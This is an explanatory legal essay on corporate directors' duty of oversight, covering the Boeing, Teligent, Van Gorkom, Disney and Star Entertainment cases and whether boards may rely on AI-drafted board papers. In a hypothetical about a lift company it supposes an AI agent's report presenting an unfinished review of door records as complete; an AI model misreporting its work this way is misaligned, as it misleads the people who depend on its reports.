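On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. To repair some rivets, workers at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts that held the panel in place, and they had not put the bolts back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. Shareholders sued again, first in a federal court in Virginia, which dismissed the oversight claims because it considered the Court of Chancery a better forum. Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, returned to the Court of Chancery to decide the new case.

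This time directors had plenty of information. They discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and its members received a risk register, reports on accidents and updates on a scheme for employees to raise concerns. Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours. The shareholders would have struggled to claim that there was no reporting system, so they argued that the reports were full of red flags, which they listed over 95 pages of their complaint. Boeing's lawyers answered that calling everything a red flag made the term meaningless.

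Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on August 13. Under the test she applied, a red flag must actually reach the directors. It must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, clearly enough that ignoring it implies they consciously disregarded their duty. It must also be closely connected to the harm that followed. She found that the warnings in the reports failed this test in different ways.

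One warning concerned stamping, which workers use to certify that they have finished a step in building a plane. The reports showed that the rate of improper stamping stayed level from 2021 to 2023 despite new training and tools. Zurn considered this an ongoing problem that managers were working on, at most a "yellow flag". The reports also covered debris left inside aircraft, poor control of tools and allegations of retaliation against staff who acted as safety inspectors. The shareholders had not shown that any of these contributed to the accident.

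The warning most closely linked to the accident was about removal records, which workers failed to create when they took out the bolts. Directors had read that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. But the shareholders could not show that directors knew what the letters were about, so Zurn ruled that this red flag had not reached them. The ruling is logical, since directors can't consciously ignore something they don't know. It also means that directors who receive a vaguer summary can be less exposed to a red-flags claim.

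### Business risk and legal risk

Zurn also ruled that some of the warnings concerned business risk. Directors knew that Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic and was struggling to recruit. They also knew that suppliers were sending defective parts and that delays forced staff to do some jobs out of sequence. These problems make mistakes more likely, but they are not illegal.

Delaware judges treat business risk and legal compliance risk differently because directors have discretion over the first but not the second. There is no single right answer to how many planes to build each month or how many inexperienced workers to hire, and judges are badly placed to second-guess those decisions after an accident. Directors may not choose whether to obey a safety regulation. Zurn quoted an earlier case: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white."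 She also cited a 2022 decision, which said that no Delaware court had ever imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, although the judge in that case could imagine an extreme example.

If the lift company's board pack wrongly described the customer app as popular, the directors would face little risk from an oversight claim, however much money the company lost. They would face more risk if the pack concealed breaches of lift safety law. In real companies, business risks and compliance failures are often hard to separate. At Boeing, for example, using an inexperienced crew was a business risk until the crew left out four bolts and the inspection was missed, which made it a compliance failure.

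Lawyers disagree on how much the 2026 decision changed. Debevoise, which advises companies, presents it as confirming a high bar for liability. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (2026), see a return to an older attitude that was stricter toward plaintiffs. They contrast it with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, in which McCormick accepted that a former executive's complaint could be a red flag and that several weaker warnings could add up to one. The facts of the two cases explain much of the difference. Regions Bank's directors allegedly responded to the warnings but took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they looked for ways to replace the revenue. Nobody showed that Boeing's directors had decided to let the company break the law.

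### Teligent and the missing slide

In one of the two Boeing cases the board received no safety reports, and in the other it received a great many. At Teligent, a New Jersey company that made generic creams and injectable drugs, reports on the critical subject reached the board only when managers chose to send them.

Teligent could not sell its products without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects factories and laboratories. In September 2016 FDA inspectors arrived unannounced at the company's main laboratory and left a letter listing five possible violations. The board met less than a week later. Before the meeting the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, emailed the chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, that "there is nothing in the slides about the FDA inspection" and that there probably should be. Richardson disagreed. He wrote that they needed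 to advise the board, but that "formal slides tend to indicate we know exactly where we are going", and that the two of them should be "aligned on what we say". The inspection does not appear in the slides or the minutes.

The board's first recorded discussion of the FDA's findings came 14 months later, after another inspection and another critical letter. Grenfell-Gardner told directors he did not expect any effect on future approvals. No board committee was responsible for FDA compliance, and it does not appear in the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings between 2017 and 2021. By August 2021 the FDA had sent nine letters, including a formal warning that Teligent's products were "adulterated". Some staff said they had never seen the manufacturing rules. A manager who promised to close a substandard area before the FDA's next visit told Grenfell-Gardner, "We don't have enough lipstick for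 that pig." Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021.

McCormick let the reporting-system claim against the directors proceed, describing the alleged facts as "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". The directors argued that the emails showed managers had told the board about the 2016 letter. She answered that this would prove only that managers could inform the board when they wanted to. A system in which managers decide whether to report on a central compliance risk does not meet the duty, even if they sometimes do report.

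She dismissed the red-flags claim for much the same reason. When managers choose and frame what directors hear, it is difficult to establish what the directors knew. The questions were "Did the flag look red? Was it waved in front of the Board?" The complaint suggested that the directors had not understood how serious the problem was, rather than that they had understood it and done nothing. She noted that the two kinds of claim often conflict, because the worse a company's reporting system is, the harder it is to prove that warnings reached the directors.

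The executives, however, had seen the letters. McCormick let the claim that they ignored red flags proceed against Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson. She dismissed the claim against the chief financial officer because FDA compliance was not his responsibility and the complaint did not explain how his silence about a consultant's bills had caused any harm. She also dismissed a claim that the officers had breached the duty of care, ruling that officers, like directors, are liable for failures of oversight only if they act in bad faith.

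In June 2026 the remaining defendants asked for permission to seek a judgment without a trial, arguing that the documents proved they had not "utterly failed" to set up a reporting system. On August 21, in *Alfred T. Giuliano as Plan Administrator for VJGJ, Inc. v. Jason Grenfell-Gardner* (2026), McCormick denied most of the request. She allowed the defendants to argue that some of the claims came too late, but whether the board utterly failed depends on disputed facts, and she was "far from convinced" that she could resolve them without a trial.

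The decision matters for boards that receive papers written partly by software. When an AI tool drafts from whatever managers give it, the managers keep the same discretion that Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson had over their slides. A rule about what must reach the board protects directors whether a person or software drafts the papers.

### Why few claims succeed

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter include an exculpation clause, which removes directors' personal liability for money damages when they breach the duty of care. Caremark had one, as do most large companies. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder who proves only gross negligence will therefore usually recover nothing from the directors, and has to meet the much harder test of bad faith. Since 2022, companies have been able to extend this protection to some senior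 officers, but not against claims by the company or on its behalf, which include most oversight claims.

Shareholders must also persuade the court that asking the directors to sue would be futile. To do this, they have to show that at least half of the directors could not consider the claim impartially, typically because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. They need specific facts to show this, before they have any general right to make the company hand over evidence. The rule also protects executives. In the 2026 Boeing case, once the claim against the directors failed, Zurn ruled that the directors were capable of deciding whether to sue the officers, and dismissed those claims too.

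Teligent's case avoided this obstacle because the company was bankrupt. A court-appointed administrator took control of its claims and sued directly, with full access to managers' emails. McCormick wrote that, given those advantages, the complaint's survival should surprise nobody.

Other shareholders must rely on section 220 of the statute, which allows them to inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The shareholders in the first Boeing case obtained more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. These documents included the directors' emails about Medtronic, which helped prove bad faith.

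In March 2025 Delaware restricted this right. Shareholders can now generally obtain only formal records, such as board minutes and materials the board received. A court can order more in limited circumstances, for example if the company did not keep minutes or the shareholder makes a strong case that particular records are essential. Under these rules, a shareholder of a company like Teligent would probably never see the emails about the missing slide.

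The shareholder would still see slides and minutes that never mention an inspection, and that can help. In the first Boeing case, Zurn inferred that if the company had not produced a document helpful to its defence, no such document existed. Formal records are therefore reasonably good evidence that a board had no reporting system, but much poorer evidence of what managers knew and left out. If AI software drops an incident from the board pack, any shareholder who later investigates the directors will read the same incomplete document they did.

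### Does the duty reward paperwork?

Critics object that a board can satisfy the duty by commissioning and filing reports, whether or not the company becomes any safer. The second Boeing case supports their objection. After the door plug accident, the FAA alleged 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier, and accident investigators blamed "systemic nonconformance issues". The board had received reports for years on improper stamping and missing records. Those reports showed little improvement, but the reporting helped the directors win.

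The law firm Debevoise tells companies that good records made at the time remain important, and that writing down the diagnosis, the person responsible and the response for each risk helped Boeing's defence. Yim and colleagues advise boards to document their oversight in minutes. The 2025 limits on shareholders' access to records give boards more reason to do so, since shareholders will now see mostly formal papers.

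The reply is that the duty was never meant to punish mistakes. Allen wrote in 1996 that no sensible reporting system could prevent every violation or keep directors from sometimes being misled. He also argued that diversified investors want companies to take risks, and that directors would take too few if they could be held liable for honest misjudgements. Shareholders who want better judgement can elect other directors. Zurn added that treating detailed reports as evidence of disloyalty would penalise boards for good practice. Boards would then have a reason to ask for less information, as Boeing's did before 2019.

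Having a reporting system does not always satisfy the duty of oversight. McCormick wrote that a judge must also look for "some indicia of effectiveness". She cited a 2013 decision against directors whose company had an audit committee but no meaningful controls.

The reply is convincing about mistakes, but it doesn't address unreliable reports. Judges have treated regular, detailed reporting as a sign that a board was trying, which was reasonable when each report took someone hours to write. A language model can write a quarterly report on every mission-critical risk in minutes, so a thick file of such reports will be weaker evidence that anyone at the company was paying attention.

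## Can directors rely on a report that a machine wrote?

Delaware directors can generally rely on an AI-drafted report if an officer presents it to them and they have no reason to doubt it. Their protection is weaker if nobody at the company checked the draft, and weakest if a director privately asks a chatbot instead. Delaware's courts appear not to have ruled on any of these situations. The best guidance comes from a statute written with human advisers in mind and two decisions about boards that took poor advice from people.

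### What section 141(e) protects

Directors could hardly do their job if they had to verify every figure themselves, so Delaware has had a reliance defence since 1943. The defence, now in subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on what its officers, employees, board committees or outside experts present to it.

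Directors must rely on any of these sources in good faith. Delaware's corporation statute does not define good faith, as the law firm Simpson Thacher points out, so judges have defined it. A director who suspects that a figure is invented and uses it anyway is not acting in good faith.

The text sets no further condition for relying on company records, such as accounts or the lift company's incident log, or on officers and employees. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, California's version is stricter because directors may rely on an officer or employee only if they believe that person is reliable and competent in the matter.

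Two more conditions apply to outside experts. The director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's "professional or expert competence", and the expert must have been chosen "with reasonable care by or on behalf of the corporation". Under the business judgment rule, courts usually defer to directors' informed, good-faith decisions. According to another National Law Review commentary, law professor Stephen Bainbridge says the choice of an expert would seem to fall outside that rule. If he is right, a judge could look closely at how a board chose its expert.

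The section protects only members of the board and its committees. It does not protect a chief operating officer who copies a chatbot's made-up account of an inspection into a board paper.

### How directors lose the protection

Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. On September 20, 1980, he called his board together without telling most of the directors why, and proposed selling the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes about a merger agreement he had not read, and the directors had no papers on the deal. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, told them that $55 was within a fair range. They approved the sale after two hours.

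In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent and rejected their reliance defence. Van Gorkom's talk did not count as a report because he knew too little about the document he was describing. Romans's remark did not count because he had studied whether a buyer could finance the purchase mainly with debt, not what the company was worth. A report protects directors only if it bears on the decision before them and deserves "good faith, not blind, reliance".

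The judges also held that the directors had to ask questions because the decision was rushed and they lacked documents. Nobody asked Romans why $55 was at the bottom of his range, or asked to see his study. If the directors had pressed Van Gorkom, they would have learned that he himself had suggested the price to Pritzker. The board did not need an outside valuation, and it could have relied on its chairman's opinion of the price, "provided that such opinion was reached on a sound basis".

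Two justices dissented. One objected that the ten directors knew the company well and had recently discussed an outside study and a five-year forecast. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a set of teaching materials, describes the decision as the only one in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for a breach of the duty of care. Legislators responded by allowing exculpation clauses, so a similar board today would probably pay nothing. But the court's account of what counts as a report still matters to anyone relying on section 141(e).

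Disney's directors fared better. The company hired Michael Ovitz as president in 1995 and let him go 14 months later with a severance package that shareholders valued at more than $140 million. The board had taken advice from a pay consultant, Graef Crystal, who later admitted that nobody had added up what an early departure would cost.

In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the judges agreed that this cost was important and that the board or Crystal could have calculated it. They upheld the dismissal of the claim anyway, because they presumed that the directors had properly relied on their expert. Shareholders can overcome that presumption only with specific facts. The court listed six things that such facts might show, which are easier to follow if the lift company's board has hired an engineering consultant to report on its doors:

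- The directors did not in fact rely on the expert. For example, they had made the decision before the consultant's report arrived.
- They relied on the expert, but not in good faith. They knew the consultant had written what managers wanted.
- They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence. The consultant was a specialist in motors and had never worked on door locks.
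- Nobody took reasonable care in choosing the expert, and the directors were to blame for that.
- The board overlooked something so obvious that it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. No director asked whether a door had ever opened onto an empty shaft.
- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The shareholders were allowed to plead their case again, and the Chancellor heard it over 37 days of trial. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling that Disney's directors were not liable (JURIST, *Delaware high court upholds Disney severance ruling*, 2006).

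### When an officer presents the AI's work

The simplest way to fit an AI-drafted paper into section 141(e) is to treat it as the report of the officer who presents it. If the lift company's chief operating officer asks a chatbot to turn the dashboard into a page of commentary, corrects the draft against the log and takes it to the board, the directors are relying on the officer. The section's text sets no conditions on how an officer prepares a report, and officers have always presented papers that their staff wrote.

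A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. It argues that an AI system is not a person who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility, so a board has to rely on the people who use and check it.

This reading becomes doubtful if the chief operating officer never read the draft. An officer has still presented the paper, but is in much the same position as Van Gorkom, who described an agreement he hadn't read. A shareholder would argue that the paper is no more a "report" than Van Gorkom's talk was. The directors would reply that they received a clear, well-organised paper a week before the meeting, whereas Trans Union's board had obvious reasons to ask questions.

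The directors' reply is good as long as they didn't know how the company produced its papers. The *Van Gorkom* majority blamed the board for failing to make inquiries that the circumstances called for, and directors have less reason to inquire when a paper looks normal. A board is in a much worse position if its company secretary has told it that executives forward AI drafts unread, or if it knows that executives have no time to check their papers.

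Even a careful officer may not protect the company. An officer could check every sentence of a paper without noticing that it reports the AI agent's unfinished review of door records as complete, and then present it honestly. The directors who relied on that officer would have their defence, but the faulty doors would still be in service.

### When nobody presents it

Some software presents figures directly to directors, for example on a dashboard that updates itself overnight. No officer or employee has presented these figures, so directors would have to treat them as records of the corporation. This is the best available reading for output that nobody checked, because the text doesn't require a person to have made or reviewed a record. The wording also doesn't require the vendor to explain how the software works.

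A count of door faults taken from the incident log is surely a record, like a sales total from the accounting system. A paragraph of AI commentary stored in the same system, such as "door safety is improving", is much harder to call one. If saving a document made it a record, a company could file a consultant's report on its server and avoid the statute's conditions about competence and careful selection. Judges are reluctant to read a statute in a way that makes part of it pointless. The wording in force when Trans Union was sold also referred to "books of accounts" and "other records", which suggests documents that a business keeps as it operates.

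A court would therefore probably separate a record of what happened from an opinion about what it means. AI sorting of incidents blurs that line. The number of "serious" door faults depends on how the software graded each entry, even though it looks like a plain fact, and the software may have closed the hospital case as a duplicate. Directors who don't know about the error can rely on the number in good faith, but it no longer protects them once they learn that the software regularly misgrades entries.

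### When the AI is the expert

Section 141(e) covers advice from "any other person" with the right expertise, while section 141(b) requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. The difference suggests that an expert need not be human, and boards do rely on accounting firms and investment banks. But a firm is a legal person that can sign a contract and be sued for bad advice. A language model is neither a human being nor a firm, so the expert would have to be the company that sells it.

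OpenAI is expert in building language models but has no particular expertise in lift doors, so a director could hardly claim a reasonable belief that it was advising on them. Directors have a stronger case for relying on a specialist. A firm that has spent years building software to detect money laundering might well count as an expert in spotting suspicious payments, and a bank's directors could rely on its alerts if the bank had chosen the firm carefully.

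Who chooses the source of a report can matter as much as how carefully they choose it. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) discusses a 2007 case in which a pharmaceutical company director defended a $3 million bonus by pointing to a report from pay consultants. The judge found that relying on the report would have been unreasonable because the company's managers had arranged for the consultants to be hired, the report addressed a different transaction, and it used inflated values. The lift company would be open to a similar objection if its operations managers picked the software that grades their own incidents.

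Vendors often refuse to reveal how their systems work, and directors couldn't follow a large AI model's details even if vendors disclosed them. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that the duty of oversight does not require directors to understand a model's internal mechanics, but does require a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise the system, taking its opacity into account. On that view, a vendor's secrecy need not prevent directors from relying on a system if the company can test it on cases where it already knows the answer.

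A board will find it difficult to show why it believed an AI system was competent if the vendor allows neither explanation nor testing. Human experts can't fully explain their judgement either, but a board can ask them what they assumed and what they looked at, as Trans Union's directors should have asked Romans.

Directors who paste the board pack into their own chatbot account have the weakest case for protection. No officer presented the summary to the company, it isn't a company record, and nobody chose the vendor on the company's behalf. An approved tool such as Telstra's Board AI agent would at least solve the last problem. Otherwise, directors are protected only if they relied on the pack itself. A director who read the chatbot's two-page summary and skipped the 218-page pack may have trouble claiming to have relied on a warning or reassurance on page 143.

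### Should the law change?

Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that existing law can cope with AI, which changes the evidence by which directors show their good faith but not the legal standard. Directors may still rely on officers, experts and vendors under section 141(e), as long as they are informed when they do so and periodically reconsider whether the reliance is reasonable. The section may give little protection to directors who adopt a system, delegate its supervision and never revisit the question. Judges do not have to evaluate algorithms, because they ask only whether the directors made a genuine effort to supervise.

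This fits *Van Gorkom* well, though the text of section 141(e) does not include the duty to reconsider. Matera's approach also works best where a person is responsible for the system, and is less helpful when a report went from software to board without anyone adopting it.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), law professors at Bocconi University in Milan, want stricter rules. They argue that courts should defer to directors only where algorithms assist human judgement and do not replace it, because otherwise the business judgment rule (BJR) could protect "abdication". According to Board Agenda, they propose a "BJR 2.0" for directors who can show that they questioned their AI tools, insisted on traceable output and wrote down why they relied on it. They would also add a "duty of AI due care", which would require directors to know what to ask about the technology but not to become programmers.

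Montagnani and Passador write about European law, but adopting their proposal in Delaware would be a large change. Under *Brehm*, directors are presumed to have relied properly unless shareholders produce specific facts to the contrary. Their proposal would instead require directors to show that they deserve protection, which would give boards a strong reason to find out how their papers are made. It would also treat a report written with AI more strictly than one a manager wrote unaided, even though the unaided report could be worse. And if boards had to give written reasons, they could have a chatbot write them.

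Delaware could make a smaller change, similar to one it made in 1987. Until then, the only outside experts the reliance defence named were accountants and appraisers, and the *Van Gorkom* judges had noted in 1985 that it did not cover advice from lawyers. The 1987 amendment widened the section to cover anyone with suitable expertise whom the company had chosen carefully. Legislators could now add AI systems that a company has chosen and tested with reasonable care. This would settle the argument about whether software can be a "person", but it would also remove one of the main legal reasons for an officer to read an AI draft before it goes to the board. That drawback seems to outweigh the benefit of clearer wording.

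In a more radical proposal, Zhaoyi Li suggested in 2024 that AI agents could serve as a minority of a company's independent directors, which would require legislators to drop the rule that directors be natural persons. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors*, reviews the idea and is not persuaded to adopt it, but she asks how different it is from what directors already do when they consult public AI tools that aren't customised for boards. She also notes that Delaware has announced plans for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which AI would direct. If the state lets AI direct one kind of company, it will be harder to argue that AI can never advise another.

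### Could directors be at fault for not using AI?

Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects directors to benchmark their decisions with AI. If most boards do this, shareholders may eventually argue that a board that didn't was careless. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, consider how AI might change how much courts defer to boards.

Delaware law already contains the basis for that argument. Directors have to consider all the important information "reasonably available" to them. In *Brehm*, the cost of Ovitz's departure counted as available because somebody could have calculated it from figures the company had. Today's models could do that calculation in seconds. They could also read all 901 of the lift company's incident reports before a board meeting, which no director has had time to do. More information becomes available as finding it takes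 less time and money.

The argument is unlikely to win a case soon. The *Brehm* judges also held that a board need not know every fact, and shareholders would still face the gross negligence test and exculpation clauses. AI summaries still leave things out, so a board could reasonably choose not to depend on them. The argument would be more plausible in an industry where a particular tool is standard. For example, a bank's directors would find it hard to justify refusing to pay for any automated monitoring of transactions.

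### What the defence does in an oversight case

Uebler shows that the Court of Chancery had limited section 141(e) to cases about the duty of care, and that by 2010 no Delaware court had accepted it as a defence to a breach of loyalty. The cases behind that rule involved directors who profited from the deal in question. Uebler, then a lawyer at a Delaware firm, thinks the courts were wrong because the statute contains no such limit. Uebler adds that exculpation clauses make the section almost superfluous if it covers only carelessness.

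The dispute over whether directors can rely on a machine-written report makes little difference to oversight claims. These claims require proof of bad faith, and the reliance defence is available only to directors who acted in good faith. A shareholder who proves bad faith therefore also defeats the defence, and if the claim fails, the directors don't need the defence.

Reliance can still be useful as evidence. Directors who received regular reports on door safety, asked about them and believed the answers have good evidence that they were trying to oversee the company, even if an AI system wrote the reports and some were wrong.

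Directors lose the protection for relying on a report once they know it may be unreliable. Suppose a lift company's internal auditors tell the board in June that the software that sorts its fault reports has closed 30 serious door reports as duplicates. In September the board pack contains a reassuring total from the same software, and the directors accept it without asking whether anyone has fixed the software. They can't claim to have relied on the total in good faith, and what they learned in June would help a shareholder prove a red-flags claim. Matera goes further and argues that signs of a malfunctioning monitoring system can themselves be red flags.

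An officer's assurance may not protect directors in that position. Boeing's directors accepted Muilenburg's assurances after the first crash, and Zurn still let the red-flags claim go ahead. The defence does not help against a reporting-system claim like the one in Teligent, where the complaint is that no regular reports reached the board.

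## What have courts and lawmakers outside Delaware said?

Directors in Australia, Britain and Germany can be liable for ordinary carelessness, while an oversight claim in Delaware requires bad faith. Whether a director reasonably relied on an AI-generated report therefore matters more in those three countries. In the most relevant case so far, an Australian judge ruled in March 2026 that two casino executives had broken the law by failing to tell their board about money-laundering risks. He cleared the seven non-executive directors and commented in the same judgment on how boards use AI.

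### The Australian standard

Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 requires directors and other officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person who holds the same job in a company in the same circumstances. The test is objective, so honest directors who did their best can still break the law if a reasonable person would have done more. A judge would compare a director of the lift company with a reasonable director of a business where faults can kill people.

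The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, can take directors to court itself, so its cases don't depend on a shareholder getting past the obstacles that stop most Delaware suits. The court can fine directors and ban them from managing companies. Australian companies may not exempt their directors from liability, so they can't adopt exculpation clauses like those used in Delaware.

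The leading case on reading board papers is *ASIC v Healey* (2011), about the shopping-centre owner Centro. Its 2007 accounts listed about A$1.5 billion of debt due within a year as long-term, and left out US$1.75 billion of guarantees that Centro gave after the year ended. Seven directors approved the accounts. They argued that they had relied on the finance staff and the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, and that the board had a vast amount of complex material to handle.

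Justice John Middleton found all seven in breach. They knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees, so careful reading would have shown them that the accounts were wrong. He rejected the complaint about volume because a board can control the information it receives and take more time when there is a lot of it. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, quotes Middleton's statement of the standard. Directors don't need "infinite knowledge or ability", but each must take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the information available, understand it and bring "an enquiring mind" to it. Middleton fined the chief executive A$30,000 and imposed no fine or ban on the non-executives.

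Section 189 of the Corporations Act sets out when directors may rely on information or advice given or prepared by an employee, a professional adviser or expert, another director or officer, or a board committee. Directors need reasonable grounds to believe that an employee is reliable and competent in the matter, or that the matter is within an outside expert's competence. They must also rely in good faith and make an "independent assessment" of the information, taking into account what they know about the company and how complex it is. If they do all this, the court presumes that their reliance was reasonable unless the other side proves otherwise.

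The Australian section differs from Delaware's section 141(e) in two ways that affect AI-written reports. First, it lacks the separate category for company records that gives Delaware directors their best argument for relying on a dashboard nobody checked. An Australian director who relied on one would probably lose the presumption and have to argue that the reliance was reasonable. Second, it requires an independent assessment, and directors who read only a chatbot's summary of the board pack can hardly have assessed papers they never opened.

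### What Star's executives kept from the board

Star Entertainment Group ran casinos in Sydney and Queensland. Some of its gamblers came through junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often lend them money. Junkets appeal to money launderers because a junket stands between the casino and the person whose money is being gambled. Star's largest junket was Suncity, run by Alvin Chau. Turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026).

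Star gave Suncity its own gaming room, Salon 95. Lawyers Weekly reports that a man who was not taking part in a junket received A$45,000 there in a plastic bag for a "personal business matter". Suncity's staff refused three times to explain the payment. One of Star's lawyers told the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, by email that such transactions were of "grave concern" and exposed Star to an "unacceptable level of risk".

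Bekier also received two critical reports by the accounting firm KPMG on how Star assessed money-laundering risk. Among other failings, Star did not ask where junket operators and their funders got their money. When the board met on July 26, 2018, the only written information about Suncity and Salon 95 in its papers was a reference in Bekier's May report. According to Lee (2026) in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, a reasonable chief executive would by then have told the directors what was in the lawyer's email and recommended suspending business with Suncity until Star had satisfactory information about its integrity.

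In July and August 2019 the media reported allegations about Suncity and Crown, a rival casino company. When a newspaper asked Bekier why Star was still using Suncity, he replied, "Why not?" A week later the board met and had before it a paper on the Crown allegations. By then Paula Martin, the general counsel and company secretary, knew of police exclusions connected with Suncity and of information from the federal police. The paper left out the substance of what she knew about Chau and Suncity. According to a commentary on Mondaq, Martin had removed information about both from a draft board paper written by a member of her team.

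The other deception involved Star's bank. China UnionPay, a card network, prohibited the use of its cards for gambling. Between 2013 and 2019, Star let customers use them to get more than A$900 million for gambling through National Australia Bank. The bank asked from time to time whether the cards were being used improperly. Justice Michael Lee called Star's November 7, 2019, email to the bank "badly misleading". Harry Theodore, a senior executive, asked for "gaming facilities" in an accompanying document to be changed to "world-class entertainment facilities". Martin approved the draft email, replying that it "looks ok", and the judge found that she knew the email was false.

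In March 2020 Bekier received a copy of another warning letter, which stated that the transactions had no gambling component. He accepted in court that he knew this was untrue, but he did not ask to see what Star had been telling the bank. Martin did not tell Bekier or the other directors that the bank had received a false answer.

### Why only the executives were liable

Bekier was the main link between the board and Star's managers, and his job included making sure that directors heard about serious legal and financial risks. Lee found that he and Martin had each committed three breaches. Lee rejected Martin's argument that her duties as general counsel were separate from her duties as company secretary and, later, chief risk officer. He accepted that she had no power to end the relationship with Suncity, but she still had to tell the directors what she knew because they relied on her to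 raise legal risks.

Lee treated the breaches as negligence and found no personal gain. Under Delaware's bad-faith test, Martin's approval of an email she knew to be false might still have made her liable. Bekier's liability for failing to ask for the bank correspondence would be less certain.

ASIC also sued the seven non-executive directors but proved no part of its case against them, according to the law firm Ashurst. Lee started from the principle that directors may rely on managers without checking what they are told. They lose that protection if they know facts that make reliance unreasonable, or would know them if they took ordinary care. Directors must ask questions when they learn something that would make a prudent director suspicious.

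Neither Bekier nor Martin raised the Suncity problem properly with the board. Some relevant facts did reach the board packs, but Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that they were sometimes buried in appendices or played down in the chief executive's reports. ASIC could not show that anything the directors had seen should have made them stop trusting management. ASIC also could not rely on what a reasonable officer would have done with information that the defendant never had, according to the court's headnotes reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*.

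In *Healey*, Centro's directors already had, or should have had, the facts that contradicted the accounts, whereas Star's non-executives had only the fragments that managers had let through.

Lee still criticised the directors, writing in June that all of them had failed, except in one limited respect, to pursue lines of inquiry with the rigour he expected at a casino company. He cleared them because of the way ASIC had framed its case, and warned against reading the result as approval of how the board worked. A regulator that framed its case around what the directors should have asked for, and when, might do better, but it would still have to prove what they would have learned.

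If a language model had moved the Suncity paragraph to an appendix or dropped it, the ruling would have protected non-executives about as well as it did after Martin's editing. At Star, ASIC could pursue executives who knew the facts, but if software had cut the paragraph, perhaps no executive would have known them. ASIC would then have to argue that a reasonable officer would not have sent the board a paper without comparing it with the source material. That argument is open to it in Australia but would usually fail in Delaware.

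### Penalties and appeals

On June 17, 2026, Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. He fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years, a period she did not oppose. ASIC had asked for A$1.3 million and eight years for Bekier, and A$1.1 million for Martin.

Bekier and Martin would have paid more if ASIC had not already agreed to lighter penalties for two colleagues who admitted breaches late in the case. Gregory Hawkins, who ran the Sydney casino, paid A$180,000 and was banned for 18 months. Theodore paid A$60,000 and was banned for nine months. Lee considered those settlements generous, but thought a much larger gap between the four executives' penalties would be irrational and unfair. He also found that neither Bekier nor Martin had shown much understanding of what they had done wrong.

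Both executives appealed on July 14, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), which gives no timetable. Martin disputes that a reasonable officer in her position had to tell the board about the money-laundering and card issues, as Neilson (2026) reports in *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties*. Bekier has 11 grounds, including that a reasonable director would not have had to ask for all the bank correspondence. He also argues that his penalty is out of line with his colleagues' penalties. The appeals could still change the executives' liability and the rule about what a general counsel must tell the board. The non-executives' victory is settled because ASIC has said it will not appeal.

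### Oversized packs and the remarks on AI

Lee complained about board packs in the liability judgment and again in a public lecture in August. According to Lee (2026), in *All the Right Notes*, a typical pack contains "executive summaries, followed by longer summaries of the summaries", then detailed papers, appendices and technical attachments. He considered each part defensible alone, but found them "oppressive" together. In the judgment, he repeated Middleton's point that boards control what they receive, which he thought company boards had ignored. He reminded his lecture audience that people had created these packs without any help from AI.

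The judge wrote that it would be "jejune" to deny that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He wanted boards to discuss its use and adopt formal policies, "rather than just wink at informal 'shadow' use". According to the headnotes, technology may help directors to understand their papers but "cannot displace human judgment". In *The role of AI in corporate governance*, lawyers at Clayton Utz (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) read these passages as fairly welcoming, since the judge accepted that AI could help directors to control and analyse their papers.

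The remarks about AI in the Star case are obiter dicta, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow. The events took place between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the case did not depend on anyone's use of AI. The rule that directors can't blame the volume of their papers has stronger authority because the directors in *Healey* raised that excuse and lost. But the non-executives at Star won even though some of the warnings were in their board packs.

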